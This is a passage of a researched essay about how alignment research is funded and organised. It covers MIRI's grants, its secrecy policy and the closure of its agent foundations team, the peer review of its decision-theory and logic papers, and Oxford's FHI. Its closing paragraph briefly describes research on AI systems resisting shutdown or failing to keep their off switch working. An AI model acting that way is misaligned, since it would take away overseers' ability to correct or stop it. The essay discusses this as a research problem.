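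All the evidence here on grant renewal and freer funding comes from biomedicine. Many biomedical researchers pay their own salaries out of grants, and losing one can mean closing a laboratory and dismissing its staff. A tenured theorist who loses a grant is much better off. Biomedical researchers are more like nonprofit employees, whose salaries depend on donors renewing their support. The comparison is imperfect because a donor who cares about AI safety does not have to satisfy a panel of specialists. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders who want riskier work should rely less on consensus and more on one reviewer's strong enthusiasm, which a private donor can easily do.

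Citations are a particularly poor measure of success for alignment theory. A paper can only be a hit if many people work on related questions, so papers on uncrowded topics are at a disadvantage. A result that appears only on a website may not enter the publication databases. Citation counts can also hide a researcher's drift away from alignment towards topics favoured by their discipline. If a professor abandoned an alignment problem for a more popular question in learning theory and wrote a highly cited paper about it, Tripodi and colleagues would record a new topic and a hit, and Azoulay and colleagues would count the paper as a success if it was among the most cited 1 per cent.

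None of these studies compares university departments with mission-driven nonprofits. Tripodi and colleagues included researchers at government organisations, but mainly to see whether their output changed as sharply as that of professors around tenure, not to test which employer got better research from similar people. A closer parallel is the NIH's own staff of about 1,200 senior scientists, who have salaries for life and don't apply for grants. Nintil quotes a 2020 review by Azoulay and Li, who knew of no empirical evidence on whether funding research in-house like this works better or worse than giving grants to outside scientists.

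## MIRI: a nonprofit free of publication requirements

There is no direct comparison of university departments and nonprofits, so the evidence has to come from the histories of individual groups. MIRI employed people to work on agent foundations from 2013 to 2024 and did not require them to publish.

### From founding to agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly tried to build a community interested in the subject.

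In 2013 MIRI took its present name and moved to full-time technical research. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits much of this change to Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, who also improved MIRI's reputation with donors. Nate Soares succeeded him.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that a nonprofit took on these problems partly because they are "often an awkward fit for academia". He hoped some deep questions would turn out to be fairly easy, and that computer scientists had missed the answers only because their usual methods did not suit the questions. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), an outside guide for donors, described MIRI's work as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

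MIRI calls its aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, gives the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, whereas a student today can learn concepts that remove the difficulty. Soares knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. The insight that removes a confusion often sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as impressive. He thought his own papers for academic venues did a poor job of explaining what had originally confused him.

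### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was considering a large grant to MIRI but could not tell how good its research was. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute.

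Open Philanthropy asked its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the work. At least three people read each of the four written papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so it presented that result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

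The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety, and agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

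One paper did impress the reviewers. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on HOL, a logic that computers can use to check mathematical proofs, and found a way to use it to reason about its own proofs to any chosen depth. Software might one day use such a method to check a new version of itself before installing it. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside referee estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The referee wrote that universities could train a few more each year but mostly used their resources for more fashionable topics. These comments are useful support for MIRI's claim to do work that departments neglected, because the referee was a specialist with no evident stake in the organisation.

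The HOL paper was also the only one of the five already published in conference proceedings, so the conference's referees and Open Philanthropy's agreed about its quality. Their reviews were less useful for judging its relevance to safety. One internal reviewer called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than most safety research, because they expected AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

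Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant mostly for reasons unrelated to the papers. It was unsure of its own judgement, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, thought MIRI deserved credit for drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and wanted to recognise the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

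In its reply, MIRI (2016) accepted that the criticisms were generally reasonable. Soares had predicted most of them, though without much confidence. He disagreed about the value of two papers that the reviewers had considered unimportant. One described a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims in a way that respected logic, so that the probabilities of two incompatible claims never added up to more than 1. The other described a method that learned from patterns. For example, if it had no practical way to calculate a distant digit of pi, it would come to treat every value of that digit as equally likely. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself, but he was interested in them because the simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted, and attempts to reconcile the methods had led to the unwritten fifth result, logical induction.

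This defence is plausible, but it also shows how hard MIRI's work was for outsiders to judge. If the value of a paper becomes clear only after long conversations with its authors, most donors will have to take it on trust. Soares traced much of his disagreement with the advisers to two larger questions. Compared with them, he thought a system whose reasoning nobody understood in principle would be harder to align, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

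### Larger grants

Open Philanthropy increased its support much sooner than it had expected. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), the next grant was $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

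Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, but it thought it now had a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It gave one reviewer's enthusiasm more weight than the lack of consensus, much as Azoulay and Greenblatt recommend.

In 2019, MIRI received a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of these grants. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts the April 2020 grant at about $7.7 million. By then, MIRI was keeping most of its new research private.

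### Research behind closed doors

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. The main goal was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in many small steps. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but much easier to understand and align. The new work involved writing software, so it needed engineers as well as mathematicians.

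In November 2018 Soares explained that most of MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

The main reason was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares suggested that such a theory might be as harmless as interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a computer's calculations without making them faster. But it might also resemble probability theory, which isn't needed to run an image classifier but was central to the discovery of machine learning. It is hard to know in advance which kind of insight one has found.

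Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings that everyone had agreed to keep private. With secrecy, they would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas, which Soares compared to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday. The notebooks became far more useful to other scientists after James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

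Soares expected the policy to have substantial disadvantages. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback from people elsewhere, and give donors less evidence on which to judge it. It would also be less able to help outside researchers working on the same problems. He still thought the policy would speed up research considerably.

The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger published a good deal on other alignment proposals while at MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski continued to write publicly about agent foundations. MIRI also supported some of Kosoy's published work. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Soares made yearly predictions of progress in each research area until Garrabrant took over the task in 2018. Such forecasts can expose wishful thinking, but the forecasters were judging their own research.

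At first the new programme seemed to be going well. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody involved expected it to end soon, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff and plans for several more. But in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

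Outside specialists might have helped him find out, but they had not seen the work. Other researchers also learned very little from the failure. A university group that spent three years on an unsuccessful idea would probably leave some papers or doctoral theses where someone else could look for the mistake.

Secrecy did not hurt fundraising as much as Soares had feared. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, compared with $1.65 million in 2015. About two-thirds of the donations it reported for 2020 came from Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki, revenue rose to $25.6 million in 2021, partly because of a large cryptocurrency donation from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Donors evidently trusted MIRI's leaders, who did admit publicly that their favoured project had not worked.

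It is harder to say whether secrecy made the research faster. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that secrecy had left him somewhat burned out and that a lack of feedback had probably slowed the work significantly. He recalled that staff assumed something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but he was never sure what. Soares and Demski both drew on their own experience, and nobody ran a comparison. Demski wrote after the policy had been in place for years, while Soares was mostly predicting its effects.

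### Why MIRI gave up on agent foundations

The project that failed in 2020 was separate from agent foundations, which MIRI supported for more than three years afterwards. But MIRI's leaders were becoming more pessimistic about alignment research in general, and MIRI began to scale back its research in late 2020. It turned to policy and communication in 2023, and the strategy it published in 2024 put both ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was going far too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere, and that only an international effort by governments to suspend work on the most advanced AI was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

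They had also become more hopeful about persuading governments. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One staff member dissented in the strategy document, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor, an arrangement in which the team would have run itself and MIRI would have held donations earmarked for it.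 MIRI did not explain in the newsletter why it rejected these options, but it praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

Given what MIRI's leaders believed, the decision was reasonable. Donors had paid for agent foundations research to make AI safe, and an organisation that no longer thinks its research can do this in time should probably spend the money on something else. The closure was not a judgment on the quality of the team's results. In 2016, the advisers had warned that the work would be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI fairly soon, so MIRI's leaders had moved closer to their critics on this point.

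But the team's future depended heavily on how soon two people believed artificial general intelligence would arrive. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, so it was not short of money. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years, and one person's was 52. Someone with a longer estimate could reasonably have wanted to continue the team's work.

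### After MIRI

In August 2024 Demski had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on looking for jobs and applying for grants. None of the applications had succeeded yet, so he set up a page on Patreon, where members of the public can make regular payments to support someone's work. He hoped this would free him from repeatedly justifying his research in applications.

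He planned to keep studying under what conditions an AI system that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue this work. He also planned to work more openly by holding research calls that anyone could attend and perhaps writing academic papers. It is unclear who employed or paid Demski, Garrabrant and the other former members in 2025 and 2026.

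In late 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The money was mainly for communication and policy, although MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. When a potential donor asked which past projects had succeeded, an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought a later, more ambitious research push had been the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing.

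The donor wanted a list of results with their costs, and an explanation of how MIRI knew its successes were real. The employee replied that MIRI preferred to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, and that donors who wanted a clearly specified product should give MIRI less money. Another critic argued that MIRI's poor record of predictions should make people trust it less. The employee's praise for the team is difficult to check, but it suggests that at least some people at MIRI still valued the research after the organisation stopped paying for it.

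### What a tenured group would have kept

If a university's leaders had decided in 2024 that agent foundations was hopeless, they could not have dismissed tenured professors for working on it under the AAUP's 1940 terms, and with two years of reserves they could hardly have claimed a financial emergency. The professors would have kept their salaries and could still have applied for grants and supervised doctoral students, though the university could have declined to replace them when they retired. Postdocs and other staff on short contracts would have had about as little job protection as MIRI's employees did.

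But it is far from certain that the same people would have had tenure by then. Someone who joined a department in 2013 would have come up for review around 2019. The letters would have come from specialists like those who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, most of whom were not impressed, though logical induction and the HOL paper would have helped. The reviews might also have caused disciplinary drift, by leading a sensible junior professor further into automated proof-checking, where the referees were enthusiastic about the technique but some of the safety advisers saw little relevance.

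MIRI supported agent foundations for about eleven years, almost twice as long as the average probationary period before tenure. For most of that time, its researchers had close to the freedom of tenured professors without first having to earn it by publishing. They lost that freedom when MIRI's leaders changed their minds about the research. Fiscal sponsorship would have given them some protection, because the team could have continued as long as any donor was willing to fund it, regardless of what Soares and Yudkowsky thought of its chances of success.

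## MIRI's results before journals and referees

MIRI did not require its researchers to publish, but they sent some of their work to journals and conferences. Outside specialists reviewed four results that MIRI released in 2016 and 2017, before it began keeping most new research private. Two are about how a rational agent should make decisions, a subject that philosophers study, and two are in mathematical logic. MIRI chose what to submit, so these papers are probably easier for outsiders to judge than its average work.

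### Functional decision theory

Decision theorists ask what a rational agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. There are two standard answers. In causal decision theory, she should choose the act that will cause the best results. In evidential decision theory, she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third answer, usually called FDT. They treat the agent's way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns a choice. In their theory, she should ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, allowing for anything else in the world that computes or models the same function.

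The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in box B only if she expects the agent to take that box alone.

| Choice | Payoff if B is full | Payoff if B is empty | Expected value in causal decision theory, if B has a chance p of being full | Expected value in FDT |
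|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $11,000 |

A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing she does now can change p, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. An agent who follows FDT reasons that the predictor used an accurate model of her decision function. If the function returns "one box", box B is 99 per cent likely to be full, and she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", box B is only 1 per cent likely to be full, and she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value under FDT as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

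An evidential decision theorist also takes one box, but for a different reason, which leads her to different choices in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential decision theorist avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, though neither causes the other's answer.

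FDT also differs from causal and evidential decision theory in a case where a driver finds someone dying in the desert. The driver, who is very good at detecting lies, offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. Followers of the two older theories would see no reason to pay once they were safely in the city. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves them behind. An agent who follows FDT would pay, so she gets the lift.

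Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the theory has a large gap. To compare her options, the agent must imagine her function returning something it does not return, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 has a different answer. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossible assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has a map of what depends on her function, and leave open how she could work one out.

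### A referee's report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, along with his reasons for thinking the theory wrong, which he considered a separate matter.

Schwarz's main disagreement is about cases such as blackmail. If someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the blackmail has already happened, but he concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced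 the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz thinks a better way to build a successful agent is to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent who cares about other people will cooperate anyway, and one who is too proud to give in to threats will resist blackmail.

None of this was his reason for asking for revisions. He writes that he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. His report made six main complaints:

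- The paper runs together what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If the box is visibly empty, someone who takes it will get an empty box, whatever FDT recommends.
- It says too little about impossible assumptions. In mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, so "FDT recommends two boxes" might imply both that box B is empty and that it is full.
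- It claims that a theorem of the decision theorist James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler principles, also covers FDT. Schwarz thinks FDT violates the theorem's opening conditions.
- It repeatedly claims that FDT "outperforms" its rivals without a neutral measure of performance. The claim is limited to "fair" problems, but a causal decision theorist would deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box.
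- It does not discuss similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.
- Its criticisms of the two older theories are mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken, and it treats disputed cases as if everyone agreed about them.

Most of the replies concerned the theory rather than these six complaints. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that his examples are impossible if predictors are perfect, because a blackmailer would never approach someone who was going to refuse. The commenter added that if predictors sometimes fail, FDT still does better more often than it does worse. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average, but didn't think this was the right test of a decision theory.

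Other replies appeared only on LessWrong, an online forum where many of MIRI's supporters write. In the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader declined to comment on Schwarz's blog because they thought he was confused about the theory. A popular reply by the user dxu argued that a person facing a blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whose choice helps determine whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz responded to it in May 2020, over a year after his post, when somebody else quoted it on his blog. This is a small example of insularity, since the people best able to defend the theory were mainly talking to each other.

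### MacAskill's critique

In September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He said that he was not much of a decision theorist and that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper. He wanted to explain why academics took so little interest in a theory that people on the forum took very seriously.

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends taking the left box, because an agent whose function returned "left" would almost certainly have found no bomb there. He thinks any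 acceptable theory must tell people to take the best outcome when they know for certain what each option will bring.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that people should judge a choice by the odds before the prediction. Someone disposed to go left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and in the remaining case is like a gambler who has lost a very good bet. Another MIRI employee described a coin toss that pays $2 for a win and costs $1 for a loss, where a predictor pays only those winners who would have paid if they had lost. Someone who would pay can expect to gain 50 cents. Someone who follows MacAskill's principle would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays them for winning. This shows that following the principle can lower a person's expected winnings, though MacAskill could accept that and still say that the person looking at the bomb should go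 right.

MacAskill's second objection is that predictors don't have to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could ask people where they come from. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, and MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for the theory. Several commenters answered that taking both is obviously right, because the choice has no influence on a prediction based on nationality. Demski was more cautious, since the answer could depend on why Scots behave as they do.

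MacAskill also objected that FDT has to draw a sharp line between a predictor and a mere statistical regularity, so that a tiny physical change could reverse its advice. A fairly convincing reply is that any theory that picks the option with the highest value will switch abruptly at some point, as when a slightly higher risk makes insurance worth buying.

MacAskill's objection about algorithms is harder to answer. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines are doing the same calculation if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different ones if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm a physical object is running, and therefore no fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's. Demski agreed that defining such dependence between predictor and agent is a big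 challenge, but argued that other theories will eventually face the same problem, and that we need facts about computation anyway to explain things like suffering.

Finally, MacAskill thought the claim that FDT gets the most utility could mean several things. Moral philosophers distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should follow in practice. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly recommending a procedure, whereas the older theories provide a standard for acts. On his view, a causal decision theorist can say that defecting is the right act but that it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski said he understood "most utility" as the highest expected value before the agent learns anything about her situation. He agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fair problems rigorously, and thought it could have done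 so in a simple game-theoretic setting.

### Which objections needed an outsider

Schwarz's complaints about impossible assumptions, Joyce's theorem and the measure of performance concern the substance of the theory. MacAskill, who had seen Schwarz's post, again raised the complaints about impossible assumptions and the measure of performance. The confusion between two questions is mainly a fault of presentation, since Schwarz suggested wording that would remove it. The missing discussion of Fisher and Gauthier is a citation problem. The treatment of rival theories is partly a fault of scholarship, though some of the alleged mistakes are substantive.

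An in-house reader would certainly have raised the problem of impossible assumptions, because the paper describes it as the theory's main drawback. Demski's reply suggests that a colleague could also have asked for a definition of fairness, although the paper does not include one. A colleague could also have corrected slips, such as the online version giving the expected value of taking one box as $990,000 in one place and $999,000 in another.

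The other complaints probably had to come from an outsider. Someone who already knew what Yudkowsky and Soares meant might not notice that they were treating two questions as one. Checking the claim about Joyce's theorem requires close knowledge of his book. A colleague who agreed that both older theories fail would have little reason to ask for a fairer account of them. The online version names Gauthier, but only in a list of six writers with similar ideas.

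This case only weakly supports the worry that disciplinary norms keep alignment theory out of journals. Schwarz thought the theory's advice was absurd and still recommended a resubmission. He also thought a few more rounds of revision could have made the paper publishable, at a time when leading philosophy journals accepted fewer than 5 per cent of submissions. He attributed the rejection mainly to a lack of clarity and accuracy, and denied that it had anything to do with the authors being outsiders. That is one referee's account, and the editors may have had other reasons.

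### The same theory with a philosopher as co-author

A second paper on FDT, "Cheating Death in Damascus", did get into a leading journal. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois, and MIRI announced it in March (*New paper*, 2017). In the story behind the title, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee, but Death has already predicted where he will be. Under causal decision theory, the more confident the man is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa, so he never reaches a stable decision. An agent who follows FDT expects to meet Death either way, and stays if the journey would cost him anything.

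Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) at a philosophy workshop in May 2017. MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version by November 2019, and it appeared in May 2020. The original abstract called the problems for the older theories "fatal counterexamples", and a draft for the journal kept that phrase. The published version (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) called them only "counterexamples", but still claimed that functional decision theory (FDT) solves them all.

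The change is small but partly addresses Schwarz's complaint about disputed cases. Levinstein was a co-author from the start, so a philosopher's involvement was not enough to remove the word. A referee or editor may have asked for the change, or the authors may have reconsidered.

A trained philosopher probably helped get *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepted, since he knew the literature and what referees expect, but he may not have been the deciding factor. The paper is built around a set of decision problems, while the rejected paper tried to present and defend a whole theory. The two papers also had different referees, and luck matters a good deal when journals reject almost everything. The comparison does show that philosophers were willing to publish FDT.

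The paper was accepted about two years and eight months after MIRI announced it. That is nearly half the average probation before tenure, so a similar wait could seriously harm an assistant professor. The wait did Soares little harm, because his job did not depend on the result and anyone could read the paper online in the meantime.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory cannot do this. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not done the calculation should presumably give it a probability of 10 per cent.

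*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 50 per cent must buy or sell its shares at 50 cents. A theorem-prover slowly establishes which sentences are true. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that a computer can run reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) exploits its prices.

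Many other properties follow from this one condition. For example, a logical inductor must eventually settle on a probability for each sentence. If the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making unlimited profit. By the same kind of argument, the prices must come to reflect any pattern that a fast program can detect, often long before the theorem-prover reaches the sentences concerned. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm meeting the condition exists. They acknowledged that it wastes computing resources and that most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and they called it "ultimately impractical".

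*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of an earlier paper, was accepted by the specialist conference Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. All five authors worked at MIRI, so it passed review without an academic co-author. Its new title used the established name for the problem. The paper also lists 12 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner, with references going back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and explains how its method satisfies them. Soares was one of the five, which suggests that working at a nonprofit did not make the gaps Schwarz found in the FDT paper inevitable.

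Acceptance at TARK is weaker evidence than a published referee's report because it comes without reasons. The short version accepted there also left out the proofs, which are in the original paper of roughly 130 pages. The referees could judge whether the condition was interesting and plausible, but they could not have checked the theorems from that version alone.

### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

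Löb's theorem is a result in logic about systems that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The theorem has a use in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and cooperate, making S true. The programs' proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S, and both programs cooperate.

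The argument assumes that the programs can search for a proof indefinitely, but a real program has to stop at some point, possibly before it finds one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and time, and used it to show that such programs can still cooperate in the way Barasz and colleagues described in 2014. The programs that Tennenholtz (2004) and Fortnow (2009) studied cooperated only after checking that their opponent's code was identical to their own, so a trivial difference in the code could stop them. Programs that search for proofs avoid this problem because they only need to establish how the opponent will behave.

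The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading journal in the field, published the result in 2019 under a new title. The article's identifier contains the year 2017, so the journal had probably accepted it well before 2019. A logician can judge such a theorem without any opinion about AI safety. That made Critch's result easier to referee than FDT, where the main question is what counts as rational. For the same reason, publication is no evidence that the theorem will help make AI systems safe.

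### Later use of the four results

Other researchers have extended Critch's line of work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about different kinds of programs that can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It cites his journal article and a related 2022 paper he wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley.

Logical induction became part of MIRI's defence of FDT. One objection to FDT is that no probability function can treat a mathematical falsehood as possible. Demski replied to MacAskill that a logical inductor has many of the virtues of a probability function without being certain of everything that follows from what it knows. But he admitted that researchers had so far used it only to build something closer to evidential decision theory.

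Philosophers now mention FDT as one of the available theories, though few seem to have adopted it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, name it among the theories that agree with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's problem. Levinstein helped develop FDT, so this is not independent evidence of its influence. In a later blog post, Schwarz gave a reading list that included Fisher's theory and the version of the rejected paper that Yudkowsky and Soares had put online.

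The dispute continues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 blog post that argues at length against the theory. According to the post, many analytic philosophers sympathise with the LessWrong community, but virtually all of them complain that its members often make philosophical mistakes, especially about decision theory.

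## Oxford: alignment theory under a philosophy faculty

MIRI's researchers dealt with academic philosophers mainly through referees, but two Oxford institutes worked on related questions inside the Faculty of Philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran from 2005 to April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran from 2018 to July 2025. FHI tried to shield its staff from ordinary academic expectations, while GPI wanted its staff to publish in mainstream journals.

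### How FHI began

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with a three-year grant from a much larger gift to Oxford by the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The fullest account of what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006 and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They had to apply for academic grants, sometimes for work they considered less important, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair number may have served the grants more than the institute's own aims. This was a form of disciplinary drift, and being at Oxford did not prevent it.

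The pressure eased when donors offered money with fewer conditions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the risks of AI, made FHI well known. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. Staff did not have to teach, and according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, they faced less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways. By then FHI's researchers had about as much freedom as MIRI's, largely because of funding from the same donor.

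### Alignment theory at FHI

FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Both worked on technical AI safety, and Dewey later studied MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. In a 2010 report for FHI, Armstrong had proposed "utility indifference", which means compensating an AI system for being switched off by exactly as much as it expected to gain from carrying on, so that it has no reason to resist. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, identified a weakness in this approach, which is that the system also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

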